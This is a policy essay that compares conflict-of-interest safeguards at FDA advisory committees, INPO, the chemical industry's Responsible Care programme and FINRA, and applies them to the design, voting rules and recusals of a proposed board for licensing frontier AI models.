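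Some medical organisations ask people who write treatment guidelines to avoid ties to affected companies for a period afterwards. David Kessler, a former FDA commissioner, thought a ban on later payments was worth discussing even if the agency lost some experts because of it. For an AI board, such a ban would have to include jobs and shares as well as fees.

### Patient groups and public speakers

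Companies can also reach a committee through people who appear to speak for the public. Gentilini and colleagues found much clearer evidence of a link between financial ties and favourable positions among public speakers than among committee members. Speakers with financial ties had between three and six times the odds of giving favourable testimony compared with speakers without them. Companies sometimes pay for patients to travel to a meeting, and the FDA encourages speakers to disclose this but can't require it.

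Patient and consumer representatives sit on the committees. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined nearly 240 meetings held between 2013 and 2022. At almost 40 percent of them, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies funded. At about one drug review in ten, a representative's group had received money from the maker of the drug under review, according to HealthDay's *FDA Patient, Consumer Reps Often Tied To Pharma-Funded Groups* (2026). The study did not test whether these ties affected votes. Even so, a civil society seat on a body that allocates computing power or licenses AI models would offer little independence if developers funded the organisation that filled it.

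### Expertise and exclusion

Excluding everyone with a financial tie can leave a committee without the knowledge it needs. Lurie and colleagues mention that no cardiologist attended a meeting on the heart risks of the diabetes drug muraglitazar, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

In 2007, Congress capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant and lowered the cap each year until 2012. The agency also halved the largest financial interest eligible for a waiver, from $100,000 to $50,000, according to Policy & Medicine. Waivers became less common. In *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, an earlier version of their paper, Cooper and Golec found that the average expertise of committee members fell sharply after the law. That is a real loss, but it doesn't show that the committees' advice got worse, since experts can also be attached to one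 treatment.

Congress removed the cap on waivers in 2012, but the FDA still granted them to fewer than 4 percent of participants in every year from 2015 to 2024.

How hard it is to find experts without ties probably depends on the specialty. According to The Tan Sheet's *Advisory Committees Free Of Conflicts May Be Unfeasible, FDA Review Says*, a review commissioned by the FDA concluded that committees free of conflicts would be expensive and slow to assemble, and perhaps impossible in some fields. Lurie and colleagues answered similar arguments by pointing out that seven of the 16 committees they studied had kept the rate of conflicts at or below 20 percent. The rate was 51 percent on the anaesthetics committee and 10 percent on the reproductive health committee. Frontier AI may be closer to anaesthetics, because so many of the people who understand the models have worked for a developer.

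There is less evidence that strict rules leave seats empty. In September 2026 the FDA began a nationwide search for members to fill vacancies in fields from cancer to medical devices (FDA, 2026). Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026) describes two official notices about the seats, but neither Akin nor the FDA attributes the vacancies to conflict-of-interest rules. The agency also had other troubles, including a plan announced in March 2025 to cut about 3,500 jobs.

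The FDA has also begun to seek advice outside its advisory committees. In 2025 it held five meetings of "expert panels", which its officials say the law on advisory committees doesn't cover. Strict rules for committees do little good if the agency can take the same question to a panel that isn't bound by them.

A compromise would be to let experts with financial ties speak but not vote. About two-thirds of the current and former members in the survey supported this. The committee would keep the experts' knowledge without letting them decide a close vote, although they could still sway colleagues who have no ties. The FDA could limit that influence by having the experts answer questions in public and leave before the members begin to deliberate.

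## Industry safety programmes in nuclear power and chemicals

Nasdaq dealers and many state licensing boards were lenient with their peers because everyone in the business benefited. US nuclear utilities had a different incentive after March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident hurt every company that owned a reactor, even those that had done nothing wrong. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The chemical industry started a similar programme ten years later, with much worse results.

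### Why competitors might want strict rules

Suppose six companies would each lose $10 billion if any one of them had a serious accident. One company could spend $200 million on a safety measure that lowers its own chance of an accident by one percentage point. On average the measure would save that company only $100 million, so it has no financial reason to pay for it. But the measure would save the six companies $600 million together, so the other five have a good reason to insist on it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes this as a free-rider problem, since the whole industry often bears the cost of one company's failure.

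Industry inspectors also know the work, and people who have run a reactor can recognise a badly managed one. Staff may speak more openly to inspectors who can't fine them, and these inspectors can ask for more than the law requires. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

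The calculation leaves out costs to everyone outside the industry. If the measure cost $700 million, the six companies would be better off without it, even if an accident would cost the public $100 billion. Companies that police one another are therefore likely to demand only as much safety as is profitable for the industry.

### How INPO inspects and rates a plant

INPO's board consists of its chief executive and the heads of member companies, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which includes a part written by INPO. A council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry advises the board. INPO has 22 members, including every company with a licence to operate or build a commercial reactor. Their dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million. INPO employs about 375 people, some of them on loan from the utilities for 18 to 24 months.

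An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. For a full review, the team usually has 18 to 25 members, including staff from other utilities. They watch the operators handle simulated emergencies, and they examine maintenance, training and management. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO shows its plant ratings to the people who run the industry but not to the public. At its annual conferences around 2010, its president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and showed them every plant's rating. Any executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

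The ratings also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers, insures plants against damage and charges less for those with top ratings. A utility that left INPO would probably lose this cover.

The NRC, not INPO, decides who may run a reactor, and it can order a plant to shut down. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it has to make sure the NRC finds out. INPO's record is therefore evidence for letting companies inspect one another, but not for giving them a vote on a competitor's licence.

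### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known success, at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, took more than three years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter, which the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric Company (1988), forwarded to the NRC. In December 1984, inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and told the company's two top executives. A year later, INPO rated the plant 5. The rating improved to 4 in late 1986, but Pate described the company's managers as defensive throughout.

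The company had hired six General Electric engineers as contractors to make the plant's operators more professional. The engineers told managers about the operators' conduct, and when that failed they went to the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on March 31, 1987 over reports that operators were asleep on shift. In the company's own investigation, witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

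INPO gave Peach Bottom another rating of 5 that September. Pate then wrote to a committee of the company's board, blaming senior management and calling the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". Several top executives lost their jobs. Trout (2025) writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that INPO brought this about by leaking damaging information to the NRC. But Pate openly asked the company to show the letter to the NRC, NEIL and the plant's other owners.

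INPO deserves credit for noticing the trouble 27 months before the shutdown, but its low ratings and private warnings didn't fix the plant in that time. The executives left only after the NRC had stopped the plant from earning money.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard study of INPO. Industry officials told Rees that before Three Mile Island each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Rees concluded that INPO had greatly improved safety, mainly through peer pressure. In a later article he called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" because the threat of NRC action made peer pressure work, which fits what happened at Peach Bottom.

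### Did INPO make reactors safer?

US reactors have improved. A typical reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to about a sixth of its 1980s level by 2010. Reactors produced 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000. Output measures reliability more than safety, but the two are related because a plant in poor condition often has to shut down.

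Progress has since become harder. INPO wants to halve serious equipment and operating problems from their 2021 level by 2030, but admits that this is proving difficult. Emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows.

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. After the accident, the NRC also ordered changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency plans. In the 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies that specialised in nuclear power bought plants from local utilities. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked these market changes to a 10 percent increase in output. Some weak plants closed permanently, which raised the average performance of the rest. Camacho cites 1998 modelling from the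 Massachusetts Institute of Technology that credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns, but a model can't fully replace a comparison group.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant reports confidential, arguing that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if outsiders could read them. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Because the ratings are secret, researchers can't check whether plants with good ratings went on to have fewer serious problems. INPO could allow such checks without much harm by releasing ratings after ten years.

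#### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid had leaked from the cooling system for years and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a steel lining about a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

Neither INPO's regular evaluations nor the government's inspections had prevented this. The NRC had considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February. The commission's own inspector general found that a wish to limit the cost to the plant's owner had strongly influenced that decision.

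INPO learned from the failure at Davis-Besse, but only after a near miss. In 2003 it began special visits to look for the kind of corrosion found there. The case also weakens the argument that a regulator will catch what peers overlook, because both may rely on the same reassuring information from the company.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the US industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada.

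Members had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required a company to keep reducing its waste but didn't say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but by 2000 it had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

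#### King and Lenox's comparison

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government, giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals, and compared each plant's emissions with what one would expect for its size and type of business.

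Companies with high emissions were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction was about 11 percentage points higher than in the late 1980s, while members' rate was only about two points higher.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap in total emissions remained, but the gap in emissions adjusted for size and business was no longer statistically significant. Their models also explained only a small part of the variation. They suggest that membership may have made careless companies look careful, or that the programme may have led the public to put more pressure on companies outside it.

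Emissions are also only one measure of safety. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later estimated that membership reduced accidents at chemical plants by about two-thirds between 1988 and 2001. The estimate is reliable only if pressure from pollution regulators affected whether a company joined but had no other effect on its accidents. If both findings are right, members worked hardest to prevent the failures most likely to make the news. An AI body might likewise focus on preventing spectacular accidents and neglect harm that is gradual and widely spread.

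#### Outside certification

The association changed the programme after such criticism. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Members later had to have independent auditors certify the whole management system every three years.

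Certification made it harder for companies to join the programme and do nothing. But auditors mainly check whether a company has a sound system and follows it, which doesn't guarantee lower emissions. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited his research with Lenox for helping the programme improve. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so their result doesn't apply to the certified programme, and the effect of certification on emissions remains unclear.

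### What separates the two programmes

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Companies share the cost of one member's accident | Yes, through reputation, regulation and liability | Mostly through reputation |
| Number of members | 22 today | About 180 |
| Sanctions | Bad ratings shown to peers, higher premiums, possible suspension | Expulsion in theory, never used |
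| Regulator behind the programme | Licenses every plant and works with INPO | Separate from the programme |

Two cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, and the programmes also differed in other ways. INPO doesn't lobby for nuclear power, whereas the trade association that ran Responsible Care was founded to protect chemical companies from harmful regulation. Utilities also competed much less than chemical companies did.

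### Would AI developers discipline one another?

#### Sharing the cost of an accident

AI developers already suffer from one another's problems. In June 2026, OpenAI limited a launch to avoid the restrictions that Anthropic faced. Trout expects that a disaster caused by one careless developer could damage public trust in all of them and bring on an "AI winter", a long collapse in investment and use.

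But an AI developer can also gain from a competitor's accident. In 1979 most utilities had a local monopoly, so the owner of Three Mile Island couldn't lose customers to a utility in another state, whereas a business that stops trusting one AI model can switch to another within days. Developers therefore have a good reason to police one another for catastrophic risks, but a much weaker reason to do so for accidents that would embarrass only one company.

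Nuclear law also makes the shared interest explicit. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every reactor owner must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The commentator Jack Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with the creation of INPO. But Congress added the rule in 1975, and the utilities didn't create INPO until after an accident. The Act also caps the industry's total liability, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out, so owners have less reason to prevent the worst accidents. AI developers have no duty to pay for one another's accidents.

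#### Few members

A small group can watch its members closely, and only a handful of companies train the most capable models. According to Lawfare, every major US developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Having fewer developers also makes it less likely that one will release a dangerous model by mistake. If each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 14 percent with three developers and 40 percent with ten.

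Close inspection would be harder to arrange in AI. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations wants engineers who inspect other companies' plants to bring good ideas back to their own, but a Google engineer who inspected OpenAI would also learn its trade secrets. An AI body would therefore need its own permanent inspectors.

The group may not stay small either, and INPO now has trouble attracting newcomers. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Several others said they might join later, and many new reactor companies have only designs so far. AI has many more newcomers, some in countries where American companies have no influence.

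#### Real sanctions

A voluntary AI body such as SAFA could use some of INPO's methods immediately. It could rate each developer's safety work and show the ratings to all the chief executives and to each company's board. This would cost little, and a board that had seen two bad ratings could hardly claim ignorance after an accident.

The Peach Bottom case suggests that embarrassment won't be enough to change a company determined to ignore it. Insurance could add financial pressure, but Trout notes that existing AI policies cover only small and medium accidents. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, wants the government to make the largest developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual like NEIL. Developers with worse safety ratings would then pay higher premiums. But if developers ran the mutual, they could raise a competitor's premium or lower their own, so independent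 staff would have to set the rates.

#### A regulator ready to act

The events of June 2026 showed that the US government can stop a model quickly. The threat of such action gives developers a reason to take a private body seriously, as the NRC gave utilities. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, also see a useful role for AI consortia, based on lessons from nuclear power and aviation, and address some of their recommendations to regulators.

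However, the NRC could rely on licences, permanent inspectors and published rules. A developer might conclude from June's informal negotiations that good relations with officials matter more than a good safety rating. A private AI body would also need a duty to report serious problems to a named agency with the power to act on them.

Even a strong regulator may weaken if the industry seems to police itself well. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh has justified this by citing the industry's own safety culture.

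## The safeguards compared, with a worked example of an AI licensing board

The table compares INPO and Responsible Care with other bodies that give companies or practitioners a say over their peers.

| Body | Who sits | Who pays | Who can overrule it | Rule on conflicts | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA (planned) | Leaders chosen by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Probably the founders | No government supervisor | None announced | Not yet launched |
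| NAIRR pilot | Reviewers, then a committee that includes resource suppliers | NSF and corporate donors | Federal agencies set its policies | None published for suppliers | Donors reserve gifts for some subjects; no data on refusals |
| ALMA telescope | Applicants, who rank one another | Public research funders | The observatory | Software checks and declarations | No clear sign of unfair ranking, but weak tests |
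| US fishery councils | Mostly people from fishing, and state officials | Federal government | NOAA Fisheries | No vote above 10 percent of a fishery | Very few recusals; overfishing has fallen, for several possible reasons |
| FINRA | 12 public and 10 industry governors, and the chief executive | Member firms | SEC | Recusal from cases about a particular party | Large fines, but missed warnings and slow rules on risky brokers |
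| North Carolina dental board | Six dentists, a hygienist and a consumer | Licence fees | Nobody supervised its campaign | Didn't keep out dentists who sold whitening | Drove out cheaper competitors |
| FDA drug committees | Outside experts | The FDA | The FDA makes the decision | Exclusion or a published waiver | Members tied only to the sponsor favoured its drugs |
| INPO | Heads of nuclear companies | Member companies | NRC can close a plant | No licensing vote to withdraw from | Reactors improved, though its share of the credit is unclear |
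| Responsible Care, 1990s | Chemical companies | Member companies | Nobody | Companies assessed themselves | Members cut emissions no faster than others |

These bodies differ in too many ways to attribute each result to one safeguard. But most conflict-of-interest rules deal with a member's personal stake in one case and do little about an interest that everyone in the trade shares. Three proposals from 2026 try to limit shared interests by changing who chooses a body's members, who funds it and which decisions it may make.

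### Thomas's self-regulatory body

Thomas wants developers to elect the industry governors jointly, instead of each sending one. A governor who needs votes from several companies has less reason to push for a rule that helps only one of them. FINRA's elections also reserve seats for smaller firms. A Federal Register (2008) notice lists three seats for firms with at least 500 registered people, one for firms with 151 to 499, and three for firms with 150 or fewer.

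Elections matter only when companies outnumber seats. If six developers filled six seats, each would probably elect its own employee. Thomas would accept one seat per founding developer at first and have the law require elections once membership passed a set number.

A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose the independent governors. Each candidate would then need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. The supervisor could veto a candidate but wouldn't have to confirm one. Only the board could remove a governor. With six industry governors, any three could block a candidate, so Amazon, Google and Anthropic, which have large financial ties to one another, could do so together. Thomas expects independent governors to counter "cross-ownership voting blocs", but this rule would let such a bloc veto their appointment.

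The board would approve rules and settle disputes, while technical staff drafted the rules and a separate enforcement staff checked compliance. Thomas worries that an industry body would write only the minimum the law required. The supervisor could therefore demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the response was inadequate.

The supervisor would also set the threshold for membership. Otherwise, existing members would decide which competitors had to bear the cost of the rules and which could vote on them. The threshold would start at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the supervisor could designate a company that had clearly organized itself to avoid membership. This is the best part of the design. SAFA, by contrast, would write its own membership criteria.

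The money would come from a levy on companies that supply computing power, with minimum and maximum rates set in law. Even a low rate could raise a lot. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, as Lichtenberg reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). The two contracts average nearly $28 billion a year, so a 0.5% levy on them would raise about $140 million a year, more than INPO's whole budget. That would pay about 140 engineers at the $1 million a year that Thomas suggests as a benchmark.

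### Separate money for standards, tools and tests

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubt that the membership of a board can make it independent. They would separate three jobs that Hassabis's standards body would combine:

- Specifications would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and no money from AI companies could pay for this work.
- Companies would pay for shared testing tools, which an engineering organisation such as MLCommons could maintain.
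- Institutions that serve the public interest would evaluate the models. One possible pair is the research organisation RAND, which can do classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which knows civil rights.

Kat Duffy, one of the three, explained the reasoning on a podcast (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, in *Lawfare Daily*). A public majority protects the public only if its members' interests differ from the industry's. The point is right, but Duffy's example, a governor from a state that depends on one industry, doesn't fit FINRA, whose governors don't represent states. The retired executives among FINRA's public governors would have been a better example.

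An evaluator who also writes the standard can choose one that is easy to test or easy for a client to pass. Separating the jobs removes that temptation, but it doesn't strengthen the science behind the tests. Elham Tabassi, formerly the chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, said on the podcast that an AI body would have to develop its measurement tools while using them. Once a model's release depends on a test, developers start training for it, and they can run it privately until they know they will pass. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's procedures and its continuous monitoring, not one model's score on one day. But a company can follow good procedures and still produce a dangerous model.

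They would also use one multiyear agreement to cover both a developer's funding and its promise of access, including access to models it uses only internally. A company that disliked a report then couldn't quietly cut off the evaluator's access while continuing to pay and appear supportive.

Neutral funding for the specifications would be hard to find. Congress can cut a budget every year, and many foundations owe their wealth to technology. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, about a panel funded by Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which they describe as rooted in technology wealth.

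Thomas's levy would count as industry money, so Nguyen and colleagues would presumably not let it pay for specifications. That rule seems too strict, since a company can't legally refuse to pay a levy. The company could still lobby Congress for a lower rate, which is a good reason for the minimum Thomas proposes.

### Conditions drawn from Meta's Oversight Board

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, base their proposal on a body that oversees a single company. Both sit on the board, which Meta launched to review its decisions about what people may post. They want AI companies to create independent bodies with at least:

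- funding that the company can't take back;
- fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause;
- members from around the world;
- published decisions with reasons;
- a defined remit that can adapt to new problems, and a duty to act;
- a clear distinction between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both.

The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions, which bound Meta to restore or remove particular posts. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta has adopted about 75 percent of them in whole or in part. That is a respectable record, but Meta may have left out the expensive parts of the recommendations it adopted only in part. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while a refused licence could cost a developer billions. Meta's compliance is therefore weak evidence that a developer would voluntarily accept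 a refusal.

The condition on funding would be easy to copy. Six developers could pay five years of a body's budget into a trust at the start, so a company that left in the second year would lose what it had paid. The developers would regain their leverage in the fifth year, when the trust needed more money.

Yoshino and Lemos find Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust innovative because directors it appointed now hold a majority on the company's board. But they criticise its secret governing agreement and its trustees' short, one-year terms. None of their conditions covers competitors judging each other, because the Oversight Board has only one company to judge.

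### A board of eight independent members and six developers

Suppose Congress created a board of 14 to license frontier models. Eight members would be independent, and the other six would work for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A proposal would need more than half of the votes cast to pass, so a tie would defeat it.

Let N be the number of members voting and D the number of developers among them. If the developers vote together, the number of independent votes they need to pass a proposal is

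⌊N/2⌋ + 1 − D

where the brackets mean that N/2 is rounded down. To defeat a proposal they need only half of the votes, which is N/2 rounded up, minus D.

| Who votes | N | D | Independent votes needed to pass a proposal | Independent votes needed to defeat one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 14 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| All except the applicant | 13 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| All except the applicant and two companies with stakes in it | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

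A two-seat majority of independents therefore gives limited protection. The developers need the votes of two of the eight independents to pass a rule, and one to defeat it. If the board had a ninth independent, the most that Thomas's plan would allow, the developers would need two allies to defeat a rule and would still need two to pass one.

How much the recusals help depends on how likely the independents are to agree with the developers. Suppose each has a 20 percent chance of agreeing, regardless of how the others vote. When all 14 members vote, the developers need two allies and would find them about half the time. After three developers withdraw, the remaining developers need three allies and would find them only about 20 percent of the time. If each independent instead had a 50 percent chance of agreeing, the recusals would only reduce the developers' chance of winning from 96 to 86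 percent.

#### Quorums and absences

The table assumes that all the independents attend. If three are absent, the six developers have a majority of the 11 votes. A by-law of a FINRA subsidiary guards against this by letting a meeting make decisions only if a majority of the board is present, including at least half of the public directors. That rule wouldn't be enough for the AI board, because six developers and four independents would satisfy it and the developers could win every vote 6–4. The board would need at least six independents present to stop the developers from winning alone.

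The reverse problem arises if all six developers withdraw. A quorum of eight, the smallest majority of the board's 14 members, would then require all eight independent members to attend. If each independent missed 5 percent of meetings, about a third of these decisions would have to wait. With a quorum of six independents, fewer than one in a hundred would. The lower quorum has little downside, since it would still require three-quarters of the independents.

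### Which companies would withdraw

Anthropic, Amazon and Google would all be excluded from the vote on Anthropic's application. After Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent. At the offer price, those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. A refusal that reduced Anthropic's value by 5 percent would cost Amazon about $8 billion on paper.

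Their shares carry no votes at Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* adds that Amazon has no board seat or observer there. A rule that barred members from voting only when their employer controlled the applicant would therefore let both companies vote. The rule should also count notes that a company can exchange for shares. If Amazon converted all its notes, which a cap currently prevents, it would own 23.6 percent of Anthropic.

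Three developers would also withdraw if OpenAI applied. Microsoft owned 24 percent of OpenAI in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a $50 billion investment from Amazon. Amazon has since completed it and holds roughly 5 percent, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Under a rule like the fishery councils' 10 percent limit, Amazon could vote on OpenAI's model despite its $50 billion investment.

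#### Cloud contracts

Besides owning shares in OpenAI, Microsoft received $10 billion from its agreements with the company in the quarter that ended in September, almost 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI has promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Contracts can influence the customer too. An Anthropic employee might hesitate to vote against a Google model while Anthropic depended on Google's chips. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute", as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

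How much a contract matters depends on its terms. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon the amounts it has committed whether or not it uses the computing, so those payments wouldn't directly fall if the board refused to license one of Anthropic's models. But a refusal could reduce the cloud companies' commissions. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, and Reuters estimated that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of such sales in 2025.

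The table compares two possible rules. The narrow one covers only holdings of roughly 5 percent or more in the applicant. The broad one also covers smaller holdings, such as the Anthropic shares Microsoft bought alongside the listing, and applies to investments and large cloud contracts in either direction. The numbers in brackets show how many independent votes the remaining developers would need to pass a proposal.

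| Applicant | Others who withdraw under the narrow rule | Others who withdraw under the broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google (3) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft (4) |
| OpenAI | Amazon, Microsoft (3) | Amazon, Microsoft (3) |
| Google | None (2) | Anthropic (3) |
| Amazon | None (2) | Anthropic, OpenAI (3) |
| Microsoft | None (2) | Anthropic, OpenAI (3) |
| Meta | None (2) | None (2) |

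Other contracts between these companies could add names to the list. The broad rule is better because a supplier can put pressure on a customer. It would need a minimum contract value, or an ordinary software subscription could disqualify a member.

### Why recusal fails for general rules

Recusal works best when a decision concerns one company. FINRA's *Conflicts of Interest* by-law requires governors with a conflict or bias to withdraw from "any adjudication of the interests of any party". That wording covers a disciplinary case against one brokerage, but not a vote on a rule for every brokerage.

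US ethics law makes a similar distinction for outside experts on federal advisory committees. Under guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, these experts may take part in a matter of general applicability that affects their employer, as long as it has no "special or distinct effect" on the expert or the employer other than as part of a class. Without this exception, a committee on pesticides could hardly include anyone who works with pesticides. The exception makes sense for a committee that only gives advice, but it would be risky on a board that wrote binding rules for six companies, all of which had seats.

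Suppose the board considers raising the licensing threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Five of the developers are training models well above the new threshold, and the sixth is training one that will use 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The proposal is worded as a general rule but would exempt only the sixth developer's model. The board could ask that developer to withdraw only if it knew about the model, so it would need each developer to tell the staff in confidence how a proposed rule would affect the models that developer was training.

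Under a proposal to raise the threshold to 10<sup>27</sup>, each of the six developers might have a model exempted. If all six withdrew, the board would lose its members with direct experience of training such models. If none withdrew, they could pass the change with the votes of two independents, and they could defeat a stricter safety test with the vote of one.

If a rule needed a majority of the independents as well as a majority of the whole board, the developers could no longer pass a lenient rule with only two allies, because at least five of the eight independents would have to support it. But they could still defeat a strict rule with one ally, since it would need eight votes in total. Letting developers comment in public and leaving the vote to the independents would be more effective, as would giving the decision to the supervisor, as Thomas proposes. A supervisor under the president's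 control might set the threshold to suit a favoured company, so it too should have to publish its reasons.

### Votes on a competitor's model

A rule that removes members who own shares in the applicant can worsen the conflict of interest that comes from competition, because it can remove the developers with the most reason to approve a model and keep some with a reason to reject it. When Anthropic applies, the narrow rule removes Amazon and Google, which would lose money if Anthropic's shares fell. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI remain, and each sells competing models or services. Amazon and Google also compete with Anthropic, so their interests are mixed, but OpenAI and Meta would mostly gain from a delay.

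A company without a seat would be in a worse position. If a startup applied, all six developers could vote, and they could reject its model if one independent member joined them. Under Thomas's plan, foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could never hold seats or vote. Excluding them makes sense for security, since some tests would require a clearance, but it makes it even more important to keep American competitors from voting on foreign models. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments, which might offer foreign companies some protection, but an allied government could favour a developer from its own country.

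The simplest protection is to bar developers from voting on any individual licence or seeing the application. The main drawback is that the board loses their expertise, but it could recover some by sending them written technical questions that don't reveal the applicant's methods. Peer ranking wouldn't help, because it works at ALMA only because there are hundreds of reviewers.

If developers kept their votes, the board could at least check for bias by comparing how developers and independent members voted on the same applications, as researchers did with drug committees. Suppose the board considers 12 models a year and three developers vote on each. If independent members vote to approve 70 percent of the time and developers 55 percent, a year's votes would be too few to rule out chance. Two years might be enough if every vote were statistically independent, but members who hear the same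 evidence tend to vote alike, so the test would probably take longer, and a biased member could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period requires someone to wait before moving between a developer and the board or its staff. A wait before appointment prevents an executive from becoming an "independent" member the month after leaving a developer. Waddell (2017), in *FINRA Board Rife With Conflicts*, reports a finding by the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association (PIABA), a group of investors' lawyers, that six of FINRA's 13 current and recent public governors appeared to have conflicts because they worked for an industry firm or sat on other boards. One had previously been an industry governor. PIABA's members have a professional interest in criticising FINRA, but the jobs and board seats it cites are easy to check.

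The nominating committee needs the same rule, or composition drift could begin there. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* notes that FINRA's nominating committee must have at least as many public governors as industry governors. If the numbers are equal, one public governor who sides with the industry gives it a majority. On an AI committee with three independents and two developers, one independent siding with the developers would also give them a majority. With four independents and two developers, it would take two.

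A long wait before appointment would exclude many specialists, so a wait of two or three years for board members, and a shorter one for technical staff, might be reasonable. Thomas thinks governors need judgement and skill at adversarial oversight more than scientific eminence. If so, the board could recruit from outside AI.

Nguyen and colleagues want conflict-of-interest rules for people who leave the body, so that evaluation becomes a profession rather than "a waystation to frontier company employment". But few engineers would accept a year without work in a fast-moving field unless someone paid them. If the body employed 100 specialists at $1 million a year each and 20 left every year, paying those 20 their full salaries for a year would cost $20 million annually, about a seventh of what the half-percent levy on Anthropic's two contracts would raise. Half pay might be enough to get engineers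 to accept the rule.

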